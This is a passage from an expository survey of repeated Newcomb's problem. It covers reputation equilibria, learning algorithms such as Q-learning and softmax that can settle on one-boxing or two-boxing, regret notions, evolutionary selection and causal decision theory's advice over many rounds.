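In a 100-round game there is therefore an equilibrium in which the ordinary agent takes one box in each of the first 90 rounds, finds it full every time, and randomises only near the end. The agent's expected total at the small stakes is 960, instead of 500. The calculation follows a method economists developed in the early 1980s to explain cooperation in finite prisoner's dilemmas. But the equilibrium payoffs depend heavily on what the doubt is about. Fudenberg and Maskin show that in a long finite game, small doubts of the right kind can support approximately any individually rational payoffs.

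### A new predictor every round

Suppose a new predictor arrives each round, sees the full record of past acts, and cares only about the accuracy of its own forecast. Permanent punishment still works with the same discount threshold, because every predictor in that equilibrium is right in its own round. But no predictor will fill the opaque box if it expects the agent to take both boxes. Alternating between taking one box and taking both earned an average of $1,000,500 a round against the fixed majority rule, but these predictors would leave the opaque box empty every second round.

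Can the agent still average more than M by randomising? Fudenberg and colleagues prove that it cannot, provided that everybody knows its preferences, later predictors see only its acts, and its discount factor is below 1. No Nash equilibrium of this game gives the agent more than M, and a sufficiently patient agent can get any average from K to M. The proof for Newcomb's problem is short. Let v be the highest average that any equilibrium offers. A predictor fills the box only if the agent takes one box with probability at least 1/2, so the agent must be willing to take one box in that round. If it does, it gets at most M now and an average of at most v afterwards. Hence

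v ≤ (1 − δ)M + δv

and so v cannot exceed M. If the first box is certainly empty, the same argument with K in place of M gives a lower limit.

An example shows what happens to the extra money. The agent tosses a fair coin each round, which leaves the predictor indifferent between its two forecasts. The first box is full. After that, the predictor fills the box for certain if the agent has just taken one box, and with probability 1 − c if it has just taken both. Taking both boxes then gains K now and costs an expected δcM in the next round, so the agent is indifferent only if

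δcM = K

With the small stakes and δ = 0.9, c is 0.556, and the agent's discounted average is exactly 10. No mixture of one-boxing and two-boxing is ratifiable within a single round, but this one is stable in the repeated problem because the record's effect on later rounds cancels the entire gain of K from two-boxing.

Fudenberg and colleagues show two ways to lift the limit. One is to let later predictors inspect the agent's randomising device as well as its acts, so that they punish it only for cheating, which means taking both boxes when the device didn't call for it. With p = 0.51 and the small stakes, the agent averages 12.45, and it has no reason to cheat if δ is at least 0.40. The other way is to judge the agent by its long-run average instead of its discounted payoff. Predictors can then keep a running total and leave the box empty whenever the agent is ahead of its target. Even if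 the target is M + K/2, the proportion of rounds with punishment shrinks to zero. The highest equilibrium payoff therefore jumps from M to M + K/2 when the agent stops discounting altogether, however patient it was before. The increase is 25% at the small stakes, but only $500 on a million with the standard prizes.

### Doubt about the agent's type

The limit of M also assumes that predictors are certain what kind of agent they face. In 1992, Drew Fudenberg and David Levine published a theorem about what happens when predictors are uncertain. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) explains the theorem with an example equivalent to Newcomb's problem. The long-lived player's payoffs are 2, 0, 3 and 1, which give the small-stakes table when multiplied by five. Each short-lived opponent wants to match the more likely act, as the predictor does.

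Suppose the predictors initially give some positive probability, however small, to a committed type that always takes one box. Then for any payoff below 10, an ordinary agent with a discount factor close enough to 1 averages at least that much in every Nash equilibrium. If the committed type randomises, taking one box just over half the time, the same holds for any payoff below M + K/2 = 12.5. The working paper's footnote has "less than" one half, which must be a slip, because predictors would then leave the box empty. Both results require short-lived predictors whose observations let them tell the agent's policies apart.

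An ordinary agent can secure the guarantee by imitating the committed one-boxer and always taking one box. Suppose the initial probability of the committed type is one in 1,000. A predictor leaves the box empty only if it thinks two-boxing is at least as likely as one-boxing. When the agent then takes one box, Bayes' rule at least doubles the probability of the committed type. Ten doublings would raise that probability above 1, so the agent can find at most nine empty boxes. Even if they all come first, its average payoff is at least δ⁹M, which is about $913,500 when δ = 0.99. Permanent two-boxing earns only $1,000, so it can no longer be an equilibrium.

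Imitating a randomiser takes much longer, because each act is weak evidence about p. With the same initial doubt, a relative-entropy bound shows that the expected number of empty boxes is at most about 340 if the committed type has p = 0.6, and about 34,500 if it has p = 0.51. The true numbers may be smaller. At the standard prizes and p = 0.6, an agent that met all 340 would need about 850,000 rounds, at an average of $400 extra per round, to recover the lost millions, so requiring an agent to be "patient enough" can be a very strong condition.

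Uncertainty about the agent thus selects among the equilibria, which repetition alone did not do, and it supports Schmidt-Petri's advice in this setting. The result does not generally extend to a single long-lived predictor as patient as the agent, because that predictor may accept wrong predictions now to influence what the agent does later.

### When reputations fade

A reputation can raise an agent's payoffs early on and still not last. Cripps and colleagues (*Econometrica*, 2004) assume that predictors see only a noisy public signal of each choice. Suppose the signal reads "one box" with probability 0.95 after one-boxing and 0.05 after two-boxing. If everybody knows the agent's type, the best equilibrium average at the small stakes falls from 10 to 9.72, because even a faithful one-boxer sometimes produces a bad signal and must be punished for it. If predictors are unsure of the type,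 a patient agent is again guaranteed nearly 10. But in any Nash equilibrium, the predictors almost surely learn eventually that an ordinary agent is ordinary.

Once predictors are nearly convinced that they face a committed one-boxer, one more signal hardly changes their minds. The agent can then take both boxes now and then and lose almost nothing, so it does. Over many rounds, however, predictors can tell from the frequency of bad signals that the agent is not committed. It cannot avoid this by resolving always to take one box. If predictors expected an ordinary agent to behave exactly like a committed one, they would learn nothing from the signals, and the agent would then have no reason to refuse the small prize.

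The theorem has three main conditions:

- Every signal is possible after every choice.
- Enough signals would identify any fixed policy.
- Predictors have a unique best reply to the committed type's policy, and that pair of strategies is not an equilibrium of the single round.

A commitment to one-box with any probability p above 1/2, including p = 1, meets the third condition. A commitment to p = 1/2 does not, because it leaves predictors indifferent, and an agent can keep a reputation for it forever. If predictors see every act perfectly, an agent can also keep a reputation for always one-boxing forever, because two-boxing even once would reveal its type. But a reputation for one-boxing with p strictly between 1/2 and 1 fades even if predictors see every act perfectly.

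This is compatible with Fudenberg and Levine's guarantee, which applies to the discounted payoff from the first round as the discount factor approaches 1, with the initial doubt held fixed. Cripps and colleagues fix both the doubt and the discount factor and look at rounds far in the future, which contribute little to the discounted total. They show, under a further continuity assumption, that play can settle with high probability on any strict equilibrium of the single round. In Newcomb's problem that means two-boxing with an empty opaque box, so an agent with a high discounted payoff may still have a long-run average of K. Cripps and colleagues suggest that a reputation lasts only if the doubt is renewed, for example because the agent's type occasionally changes.

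### A predictor that might still change the box

Weber gets one-boxing as an equilibrium without repetition by changing when the predictor moves. The predictor first fills the opaque box or leaves it empty, and the agent then chooses without seeing the contents. The agent believes that with probability w the predictor can still observe the agent's strategy and revise the contents before the agent is paid. The predictor loses whenever the contents don't match the choice, and it leaves the box empty if the agent randomises.

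Let x be the amount first placed in the box. Taking one box is worth (1 − w)x + wM, and taking both is worth K + (1 − w)x. The initial amount cancels, so a risk-neutral agent takes one box when

w ≥ K/M

The predictor knows w, works out the choice and sets the first amount to match, so in equilibrium it never has to change anything. The threshold equals the one for the discount factor because in both cases the agent gives up a certain K for influence over M. The agent weights that influence by w here and by δ in the repeated game. Weber adds that if agents' beliefs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a predictor that knew nothing about individual agents could predict one-boxing every time and be right in 99.9 per cent of cases with the standard prizes.

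A risk-seeking agent can prevent this. With the small stakes and utility equal to the square of the money, the agent takes one box when w is at least 0.25 if it thinks the box was first empty, but only when w is at least 0.625 if it thinks the box was first full. At w = 0.4, it therefore takes one box if it expects an empty box and both if it expects a full one, so the predictor cannot choose a first amount that is sure to match the agent's choice. The predictor could secure perfect prediction only by threatening never to fill the box, even after seeing the agent take one box. Weber rejects that threat as not credible because the predictor would then prefer to fill it.

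Weber presents the game as a resolution of Newcomb's paradox, but the resolution depends on giving the agent a possible causal influence on the boxes' contents. In the original problem nobody can change the contents, so w is 0 and taking both boxes is the best choice in the game, and a causal decision theorist could accept every step of this argument.

### Governments and expectations

Economists have found the same structure in monetary policy, where the government is the agent and the public is the predictor. Weber credits the comparison to Frydman, O'Driscoll and Schotter (1982) and to the philosopher John Broome (1989). The table gives Broome's ranking of the outcomes from the government's point of view.

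| | Public expects no expansion | Public expects expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Government holds the money supply | no change (second best) | recession (worst) |
| Government expands it | more employment (best) | inflation (third best) |

Expansion corresponds to taking both boxes, and it is better for the government whatever the public expects. The public can work this out, so it expects expansion, and the government gets inflation. Frydman and his co-authors connect this with work by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, who showed in 1977 that a government that cannot bind its future choices does worse than one that can.

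A single worker or shopkeeper has too little influence to accept a wrong forecast now for the sake of better policy later, so the public resembles a succession of short-lived predictors that each want to be right. The results for such predictors suggest that, with repetition, a sufficiently patient government could keep the second-best outcome, because one surprise expansion would make people expect inflation from then on. If people see policy only through unreliable statistics, a reputation for restraint might fade, as it does in Cripps and colleagues' model. How patient the government must be depends on the size of the gain from a surprise relative to the later losses, which Broome's ranking does not include.

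## Whether learning leads to a stable strategy

An agent that has never seen the payoff table must learn what each act earns by trying it. The simplest method is to keep an average payoff for each act and usually take the act with the higher average. In repeated Newcomb this method can mislead, because trying an act may earn a different amount than habitually taking it would.

### An average for each act

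Bell and colleagues study learners that store an estimate Q(a) of each act's value. After taking act a and receiving payoff r, the learner moves its estimate part of the way towards r:

new Q(a) = (1 − α) × old Q(a) + α × r

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the newest payoff. If α is 1/n on the nth trial of an act, the estimate is the plain average of its payoffs. The learner also needs a rule for choosing. An ε-greedy learner takes the act with the highest estimate, except in a small fraction ε of rounds, when it tries something else. A softmax learner takes each act with a probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/β), where β is the temperature. It chooses almost at random when β is high and nearly always takes the act with the highest estimate when β is low.

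Against an act-reading predictor with R = 0.9 and the standard prizes, the learner's payoff estimates approach $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both, whatever its policy, so it learns to one-box.

A policy-reader with response function f(p) = Rp + (1 − R)(1 − p) gives the same V(p) as the act-reader for every p. Against this predictor, at p = 0.5, one-boxing averages $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000, so the learner two-boxes more often. At p = 0.25, the box is full only 30 per cent of the time, and the averages are $300,000 and $301,000. The learner now earns almost $200,000 less a round, but two-boxing still looks $1,000 better because both estimates have fallen equally. If the estimates keep up with the changing policy, the learner drifts to p = 0, where it earns $101,000 a round. If it had kept choosing at random, it would have earned $500,500 a round.

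The two learners end up far apart because their predictors respond to different things when filling the box. An act-reader fills it more often in the rounds in which the learner takes one box, so the difference between the two averages includes the predictor's response. A policy-reader responds to p, which is the same in a given round whichever act the learner takes.

Bell and colleagues give an everyday example with self-driving cars. Suppose that, in a trial, a car picks a careful or an aggressive driving style at random each day, and other drivers cannot tell which. The trial might well favour careful driving. But once everybody knows that these cars are always careful, other drivers may cut in front of them more often, making journeys longer than the trial suggested.

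A record-reading predictor causes the same trouble, though here there is a remedy. Suppose the predictor expects a repeat of the last choice. With a steady p, the last choice carries no information about the current one, so two-boxing again averages K more. The remedy is to keep separate estimates for rounds that follow one-boxing and rounds that follow two-boxing, and to move each estimate towards r plus δ times the highest estimate for the next round. This is Q-learning, a standard algorithm for problems in which acts change the agent's situation. With the small stakes and δ = 0.9, the estimates approach these values:

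| | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| After one-boxing | 100 | 96 |
| After two-boxing | 90 | 86 |

One-boxing leads by δM − K = 4 in both rows, so the learner finds the optimal strategy. Patience alone would not have helped, because with a single pair of estimates the term for the next round is the same for both acts and cancels out of the comparison.

### Where a learner can settle

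Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable policy, meaning one that uses only acts with the highest act value. The proof assumes that the learner's estimates become accurate if the policy converges, and that the learner in the long run stops taking acts whose estimates are clearly below the best.

A learner with accurate estimates cannot settle on a mixture in which one act is worth less than another, because it would eventually detect the gap and stop taking the worse act. Nor can it settle on a pure policy when an unused act is worth more, as long as it tries every act infinitely often and so learns what each is worth. Q-learning and two common related algorithms meet the accuracy condition if they explore in this way, their learning rates are suitable and payoffs vary continuously with the policy. Against a policy-reader in Newcomb's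 problem, they can settle only on two-boxing.

A learner that stops exploring only has to meet the weak version of ratifiability, which always one-boxing satisfies. For example, a learner might try two-boxing a few times early on, while p is low and the opaque box is usually empty, and record payoffs of about 5. If it later moves to one-boxing and never experiments again, it earns 10 a round from then on. But a learner that stops exploring too soon can just as easily get stuck on two-boxing, or on the worst pure policy in any other problem.

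The theorem does not establish whether the policy converges. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is an even mixture of the two cities. An ε-greedy learner always chooses one city with higher probability than the other, so its policy can never converge.

### Experiments with mixtures

A softmax learner can maintain a mixed strategy. Bell and colleagues tested whether it finds one in the asymmetric version of Death in Damascus, where the ratifiable and optimal policy is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3. They chose this version because the solution to the symmetric version is an even split, which a softmax learner also plays at a high temperature before it has learned anything.

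They set the temperature in round n to n raised to the power −a, so a larger a means faster cooling. Each run lasted 5,000 rounds and counted as a success if the final estimate for Aleppo was at least 5.5. They made 20,000 runs for each value of a that is a multiple of 0.025, and 510,000 for each multiple of 0.005 between 0.5 and 0.55. The learner reliably reached the mixture if it cooled slowly enough. They made the extra runs because the success rate had a kink at a = 0.5, which they consider genuine.

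The 5.5 cutoff separates the mixture, under which Aleppo is worth 6.67, from the habit of always going to Aleppo, under which it is worth 5. The test is loose because Aleppo is already worth 5.5 to someone who stays in Damascus one time in ten. The kink may come from sampling error, which shrinks roughly as n to the power −0.5 for an average of n payoffs. If the temperature falls faster than that, chance differences between a softmax learner's estimates lead it to choose one option almost every time.

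Slow cooling does not always help. Bell and colleagues constructed a three-act example, the Repellor Problem, in which a broad class of learners almost surely never settles. Call the probabilities of the acts p₁, p₂ and p₃. The first act is worth p₂, the second p₃ and the third p₁, and there is a bonus if all three probabilities exceed 1/4. The bonus for act i is

4 × 13³ × pᵢ × (p₁ − 1/4)(p₂ − 1/4)(p₃ − 1/4)

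The even mixture is the only ratifiable policy, and under it every act is worth about 2.03. If the learner moves slightly away, to probabilities of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, the acts are worth 2.05, 1.94 and 1.92 respectively. The act it uses most is now worth the most, so it uses that act even more. Once any probability has dropped to 1/4, the bonus is gone. The remaining payoffs make the learner cycle among the acts, because whenever it mostly uses one act, a different act is worth the most.

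The even mixture is also the optimal policy here, and no policy without the bonus averages more than 1/3. The theorem covers learners that explore infinitely often, use the same learning rate for every act, and respond ever more sharply to small differences between estimates. Softmax learners respond this way as their temperature falls to zero.

A learner is sometimes better off not settling on a stable strategy. In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, the opponent samples its move from the learner's own probabilities, and the learner gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. The only ratifiable policy is the even mixture, which averages −3 per round, the lowest of any policy. Always choosing rock leads to a draw every round and averages 0, but it is not ratifiable because paper would have beaten the opponent's rock.

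Bell and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that softmax learners whose temperature falls slowly never settle on a stable strategy in this game. The published evidence for softmax is five runs with a temperature of 1/log t in round t, in which the probability of rock kept rising and falling. They also show five runs of an ε-greedy learner with ε = 0.01, which switched its favourite action in ever longer cycles. Whenever such a learner has a favourite, its policy averages about −0.09, far better than the mixture it would have to adopt to settle.

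### Frequencies without a settled policy

An agent that keeps changing its policy may still take each act in a steady proportion of rounds. Bell and colleagues give three conditions on these long-run frequencies. The conditions apply to learners that almost always take the act with the highest estimated value, in problems where nothing carries over from one round to the next.

- All acts with a positive frequency must be equally good when the agent takes them every time.
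- If there is more than one such act, then for each of them some other act must be at least as good while the agent is mainly taking the first. Otherwise the agent would never have a reason to switch.
- An act that the agent keeps trying may have a frequency of zero only if it looks no better than some main act when tried, or is worse than the main acts when adopted outright. This assumes that nearly all the trials happen while a main act is in use.

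In Death in Damascus, always staying and always leaving both earn 0, so a learner may spend half its rounds in each city. This earns less than the even mixture, because Death knows which city the learner currently favours. A learner that picks its current favourite 95 per cent of the time averages 20 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.95 a round, compared with 5 for the even mixture.

In the asymmetric version, always going to Aleppo earns more than always staying in Damascus, so the two cities cannot both have a positive frequency. The third condition rules out staying in Damascus in almost every round. If the frequencies converge, the learner therefore goes to Aleppo in almost every round and averages 5, while a softmax learner can average 6.67.

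More surprisingly, in Newcomb's problem with the small stakes and the proportional response, the conditions allow an ε-greedy learner to one-box in nearly every round, although one-boxing is not ratifiable. A calculation shows how this can happen for a learner that averages over all past rounds and takes the option it currently ranks highest in 95 per cent of rounds.

While the learner favours one-boxing, one-boxing earns 9.5 on average, and the occasional two-boxing earns 14.5. These trials raise two-boxing's average above one-boxing's, so the learner switches to favouring two-boxing. The opaque box is then nearly always empty and two-boxing earns 5.5, so its average soon falls and the learner returns to one-boxing. In the long run, the learner favours one-boxing in about 94 per cent of rounds and earns 9.47 on average. With less exploration, its average earnings approach 10.

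This does not contradict the theorem on ratifiable policies, because the learner's policy never settles but keeps jumping between p = 0.95 and p = 0.05. In every round the learner takes the act it currently favours with probability 0.95, so a predictor that reads its policy can nearly always predict its act. The averages are therefore much like those against an act-reader.

The outcome also depends on how the learner starts. If it two-boxes for long enough at the beginning, one-boxing averages 0.5 and two-boxing 5.5, so it keeps favoring two-boxing and earns 5.25 a round. A learner that values acts is therefore sure to end up two-boxing against a policy-reader only if the learner's policy settles and it keeps exploring.

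### Regret

Another way to judge a learner is by its regret, the amount by which some fixed alternative would have beaten it. In the usual definition, the alternative faces the same situation in each round as the learner did. Let the boxes be already filled when the agent chooses, as they are with a record-reader or a policy-reader. Someone who took both boxes in every round, with the same contents, would have earned K more each time the learner took one. Hence

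regret compared with always two-boxing = K × number of one-boxings

A no-regret algorithm's regret per round shrinks to zero. Here this means that the proportion of one-boxing must also shrink to zero. Against a predictor that expects the agent to repeat its last choice, such an algorithm ends up earning K a round. Its regret is still low, because taking one box in those same rounds would have earned nothing.

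Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, object to the usual definition of regret because it assumes that the other party reacts to what the learner really did while the learner "somehow manages to secretly play" a different sequence. An algorithm can then have low regret by choosing acts after which every alternative earns just as little. They propose policy regret, which compares the learner's total with what the alternative would have earned if the other party had reacted to it from the start. Against a predictor that expects the player to repeat the previous choice, always two-boxing has no regret in the usual sense, but its policy regret is about M − K, or $999,000, per round.

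*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether an algorithm with no policy regret must also have no ordinary regret. Constant one-boxing in repeated Newcomb is a counterexample. It has no policy regret against this predictor if the learner is compared only with agents that always take the same act, but its ordinary regret grows by K every round.

No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every possible opponent. Arora and colleagues prove this with an opponent that bases all later losses solely on the agent's first action. In Newcomb's problem, this would be a predictor that leaves the opaque box empty in every later round if the agent's first choice was the wrong one. The agent may not find out which choice is wrong until after it has chosen, when it can no longer avoid the losses.

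Another opponent runs its own copy of EXP3, a popular learning algorithm, and sets the loss from each act equal to the probability that EXP3 would choose it. This resembles Death in Damascus. A learner that uses EXP3 drifts to an even mixture and keeps losing. A player who sticks to any one act soon loses almost nothing, because the copy gives that act a low probability after seeing the player's record. It therefore helps to differ from the algorithm the predictor simulates.

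If the opponent remembers only the last m rounds, there is a simple repair. The learner picks an act, repeats it for a block of more than m rounds, and treats the average payoff of the block as a single result. With the small stakes, blocks of ten rounds and a predictor that expects a repeat, the results are as follows:

| | One-boxing block | Two-boxing block |
|---|---|---|
| Previous block was one-boxing | 10 | 6 |
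| Previous block was two-boxing | 9 | 5 |

One-boxing is better by 4 in both rows, so an ordinary no-regret algorithm applied to the blocks learns to one-box. Arora and colleagues prove that if the original algorithm's regret over N rounds grows like N to the power 1/2, the policy regret of the block version grows at most like N to the power 2/3. Their guarantee is relative only to agents that always take the same act, so it does not ensure that the learner earns the 11.67 that the best cycle earns against a predictor that counts the last three choices.

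The same device works against a policy-reader with a proportional response. After the learner has drawn its act for the block, its policy for the other nine rounds is pure, and the predictor can read it. A one-boxing block averages 9 + p per round and a two-boxing block 5 + p, where p is the probability of drawing one-boxing. One-boxing earns more if blocks last at least three rounds.

### Following the slope of the payoff

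Some learning algorithms keep no value for each act. They adjust the policy directly, in whichever direction seems to raise the average payoff. The standard estimate of this direction, called a policy gradient, multiplies the payoff of each round by the rate at which the logarithm of the chosen act's probability changes with p. With two acts, a payoff r contributes

- r/p if the agent took one box
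- −r/(1 − p) if it took both

One-boxing happens with probability p and earns Q₁(p) on average, and two-boxing happens with probability 1 − p and earns Q₂(p). The expected contribution is therefore

p × Q₁(p)/p − (1 − p) × Q₂(p)/(1 − p) = Q₁(p) − Q₂(p)

This is the slope of V(p) without the term for the predictor's response to p. The usual derivation omits this term because it assumes that an act's payoff does not depend on how likely the agent is to take it.

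Against an act-reader, the missing term is zero, and the algorithm correctly moves towards one-boxing when R exceeds the threshold. Against a policy-reader with the small stakes and the proportional response, the estimated slope is −5 at every p, but the true slope is +5. The algorithm therefore lowers p until it always takes both boxes, and its income falls from up to 10 a round to 5. Subtracting a constant from every payoff, a common way to reduce noise in the estimate, leaves its expected value unchanged, and more data makes the estimate more precise without correcting its sign.

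An agent can measure the full slope by following one policy for many rounds and then another. Suppose it follows p = 0.5 for 1,000 rounds and then p = 0.6 for another 1,000. The expected average payoffs are 7.5 and 8, so raising p looks worthwhile. The difference is about twice its standard error (the typical size of its chance variation). The comparison works because the predictor responds to each policy while the agent is using it.

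Trial and error of this sort may take a very long time to find a profitable mixture. Against the majority-of-three predictor with the small stakes, p = 0.908 earns 0.22 more than always one-boxing, but it takes about 365 rounds at that mixture for the gain to reach twice its standard error. With the standard prizes, the same level of confidence takes nearly 50 million rounds, because the best mixture earns only about eight cents more and very rare losses of a million dollars add a great deal of noise. An agent that starts near two-boxing and searches only in small steps can also get stuck there, since V(p) falls as p rises from 0 to 0.092.

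Bell and colleagues leave policy gradients to future work, but mention the possibility of learning a function that predicts the payoff of a whole policy. They say this would in principle avoid the problems they describe, though its practicality is unproven.

The same split between stable and optimal policies appears in performative reinforcement learning, which studies agents whose policies, once in use, change the payoffs and workings of their environment. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an earlier method that repeatedly retrains the agent, each time holding the environment fixed as the current policy has shaped it. This method is designed to find a stable policy, which may be worse than the optimal one. In Newcomb's problem it would settle on taking both boxes after one step, because that is always the best policy when the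 boxes' contents are held fixed. The 2025 paper's goal is an algorithm that reaches the optimal policy instead.

### Selection among whole strategies

In an evolutionary model, strategies spread according to their total success rather than how each act does against a fixed prediction. Albert and Heiner (2001), in *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, model random meetings between predictors and the players whose choices they predict. Players who take their own predictability into account when calculating expected utilities one-box, and those who ignore it two-box. The predictors can observe which type they face, and evolution favours the one-boxers. Albert and Heiner add a causal analysis to show that the result needs no unusual assumptions about causation.

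Suppose predictors recognise the types perfectly and each type multiplies in proportion to its payoff. At the small stakes, one-boxers earn 10 and two-boxers 5, so the ratio of one-boxers to two-boxers doubles every generation. If one player in 1,000 is a one-boxer at the start, one-boxers form a majority after ten generations at the small stakes and after one generation at the standard prizes.

The result depends heavily on what the predictors can observe. Suppose a third type appears that looks like a one-boxer but takes both boxes, as Mackie's ideal character would. It earns 15 as long as predictors trust its appearance, so it spreads faster than honest one-boxers. A predictor that maximizes accuracy stops filling the box when impostors make up more than half of the players who look like one-boxers. From then on, both kinds of two-boxer earn 5 and honest one-boxers earn nothing.

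Learning within one lifetime can also favour one-boxing. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, considers a learner that faces a series of similar Newcomb-like problems and repeats acts that have been followed by high payoffs, a rule psychologists call the law of effect. Oesterheld shows that this rule leads to evidential decision theory (EDT). The average payoff that has followed an act is an estimate of the expected payoff given that act, which is what EDT maximises.

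Oesterheld also co-wrote the paper with Bell, in which the learners follow much the same rule and can end up two-boxing. The two results are compatible because the learners assign values to different things. Bell and colleagues point out that earlier work, including Oesterheld's and Albert and Heiner's, usually attaches values to policies, or to whatever the agent chooses. Their own learners choose policies but attach values to acts.

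Giving each policy its own average helps only if the predictor knows which policy is in use. Suppose the learner draws a value of p at random from a list at the start of each round, and the predictor knows how often it draws each value but not which one it has drawn this time. With the proportional response, the predictor fills the box with a probability equal to the overall average of p. This probability is the same whichever value the learner has drawn, so p = 0 has the highest average payoff in the list. The learner then draws p = 0 more often and becomes a two-boxer. To learn the optimal strategy, it would have to compare different ways of drawing from the list.

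### Learners that predict themselves

A more ambitious learner would model both the predictor and itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of agents that hold probabilistic beliefs about a whole universe, including their own behaviour. Such an agent predicts its own acts along with everything else it will observe, so an act can be evidence about what others do. It reasons much as EDT recommends, and can justify cooperating with an identical copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma.

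Their main result on long-run behaviour assumes a "grain of truth", meaning that the agent gives positive probability to the universe it actually lives in. Such agents come to play an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others. In the version for repeated games, the players choose independently within each round, given the past. The theorem therefore fits a predictor that reads the record of past play and has its own aims, if that predictor is itself such an agent. It does not directly cover a predictor with special access to the agent's current action.

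Even where it applies, the result does not single out one-boxing. Meulemans and colleagues build on an older equilibrium concept from Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, which requires an agent's beliefs to agree with what happens but allows the agent to be wrong forever about what would follow an act it never takes. If the new concept is read the same way, both one-boxing and two-boxing can last in Newcomb's problem. An agent may believe that the opaque box is full if it takes one box and empty if it takes both. It takes one box and finds the million every time, so nothing contradicts its belief. Another agent may believe that the box is empty whatever it does. It takes both, and a predictor that expects this leaves the box empty, so nothing contradicts that belief either.

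Experimenting would test such beliefs, but it can greatly reduce the agent's payoff. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) notes that an agent that maximises expected payoff by its own beliefs may never learn to act optimally, even with a grain of truth, because a single wrong act can cause a permanent loss. For example, a predictor might expect two-boxing forever after the agent two-boxes once. An agent that tries two-boxing in 1 per cent of rounds will trigger this after about 100 rounds on average.

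In Thompson sampling, an agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. The 2016 paper proves that if all the players do this over the paper's very broad class of environments, they eventually come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium. But when the predictor is a player that wants to be right, permanent two-boxing and permanent one-boxing are both equilibria of the repeated game for a patient agent, so the theorem does not determine which one the players will learn.

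## Causal decision theory over many rounds

In the repeated problem, causal decision theory (CDT) gives different advice depending on what the agent is choosing and when.

### Acts, later effects and commitments

If the predictor has already filled the boxes and nothing the agent does now will affect a later round, then CDT recommends taking both boxes, because together they hold K more than the opaque box alone.

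Now suppose the predictor will use today's choice to forecast tomorrow's. Taking one box still costs the agent K today, but it also makes the predictor more likely to fill the opaque box later, which matters under CDT because it is a causal effect. If the predictor expects the agent to repeat today's choice, then under CDT the agent should take one box as long as its discount factor is at least K/M.

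CDT can also evaluate a commitment to a policy. If the agent can commit before the predictor makes any forecast, the policy will cause the forecasts, so CDT recommends committing to the optimal policy. With a proportional response, the optimal policy is to always take one box. With a threshold at 1/2, it is to take one box just over half the time. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, note that an agent following CDT should even pay to commit if necessary.

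These answers can conflict within one agent, for example when a predictor scans the agent once and then decides whether to fill the opaque boxes for the next 100 rounds. At the small stakes, committing to one-boxing before the scan raises the agent's total from 500 to 1,000, so the agent should pay up to 500 to make the commitment. After the scan, the opaque boxes are full and taking both boxes every time would bring 1,500, so the agent should now pay up to 500 to be released. With the standard prizes, the commitment is worth $99.9 million and the release $100,000. The commitment works only if no release is for sale, because a predictor that foresaw the release would leave the boxes empty.

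If the predictor scans the agent before every round, the conflict concerns only the current round. An agent whose boxes are already full or empty should take both today and commit to one-boxing from tomorrow. If the agent would always take both boxes without a commitment, and the predictor would expect this, then with the small stakes and δ = 0.9, a commitment that starts tomorrow is worth 45 and one that also covers today is worth 40.

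A causal theorist can explain these reversals, as Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge, because a commitment affects what goes into the boxes only if the agent makes it before the scan. But CDT's advice then depends on the date of the scan. Cooper and colleagues point out that if the predictor works from the agent's DNA at birth, CDT recommends two-boxing at every later point in the agent's life. An agent facing such a predictor never has a causal reason to commit to one-boxing, however many rounds it expects to play.

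### Deliberation as a process

In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is better by K whatever the agent believes about the opaque box. Death in Damascus is harder for CDT because the city it recommends depends on where the man thinks Death is, which changes as he deliberates. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, describes CDT as weighting an act's payoffs by the probabilities of "dependency hypotheses", which are complete accounts of how the things the agent cares about might depend on what it does. The man has two such hypotheses, that Death is in Damascus and that Death is in Aleppo, and leaning towards a city makes him more confident that Death is there.

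Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation as a series of adjustments. At each step, the agent compares the expected payoff of each act with that of its present state of indecision. It becomes more inclined towards the acts that do better, then revises its beliefs about the prediction.

Suppose the man is 60 per cent inclined to stay in Damascus and thinks Death has foreseen this. Staying is worth 4, leaving is worth 6, and his present state of indecision is worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.8. He therefore becomes more inclined to leave. His inclinations stop changing when they are evenly split, where staying, leaving and indecision are each worth 5.

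This deliberational equilibrium has the same probabilities as the ratifiable mixture. The two always match if the predictor responds to an inclination as it would to a policy with the same probabilities, because no act has a higher value than the agent's present state if and only if every act it might still take has the highest act value. In Newcomb's problem, deliberation ends in two-boxing from any starting point. In the coordination game against a copy, an agent whose first inclination towards a is below 1/3 ends up choosing b. If it then starts each new deliberation from its last conclusion, it will earn 1 per round forever instead of 2.

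Causal theorists disagree about what an agent should do when deliberation ends in a tie. Frank Arntzenius treats the end state as a mixed decision. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that this proposal often relies on miscalculating expected utility, and tentatively defends James Joyce's alternative. For Joyce, deliberation settles the agent's beliefs, and the agent may then choose any act with the highest expected utility given those beliefs.

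The difference matters more over many rounds. An agent that breaks each tie at random averages 5 against a Death who cannot foresee the result. An agent that breaks ties alphabetically always goes to Aleppo, and a Death who has learned this habit always meets it there. The agent could learn this habit too, and would then no longer be evenly undecided when it deliberates. To remain in equilibrium, it needs a way of breaking ties whose results it cannot foresee either.

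### What CDT will pay for a coin

In "Dicing with Death" (2014), Arif Ahmed adds a merchant who sells coin tosses. For a small fee, the man can let a fair coin choose his city. Death can foresee whether he will buy the toss but not how the coin will land.

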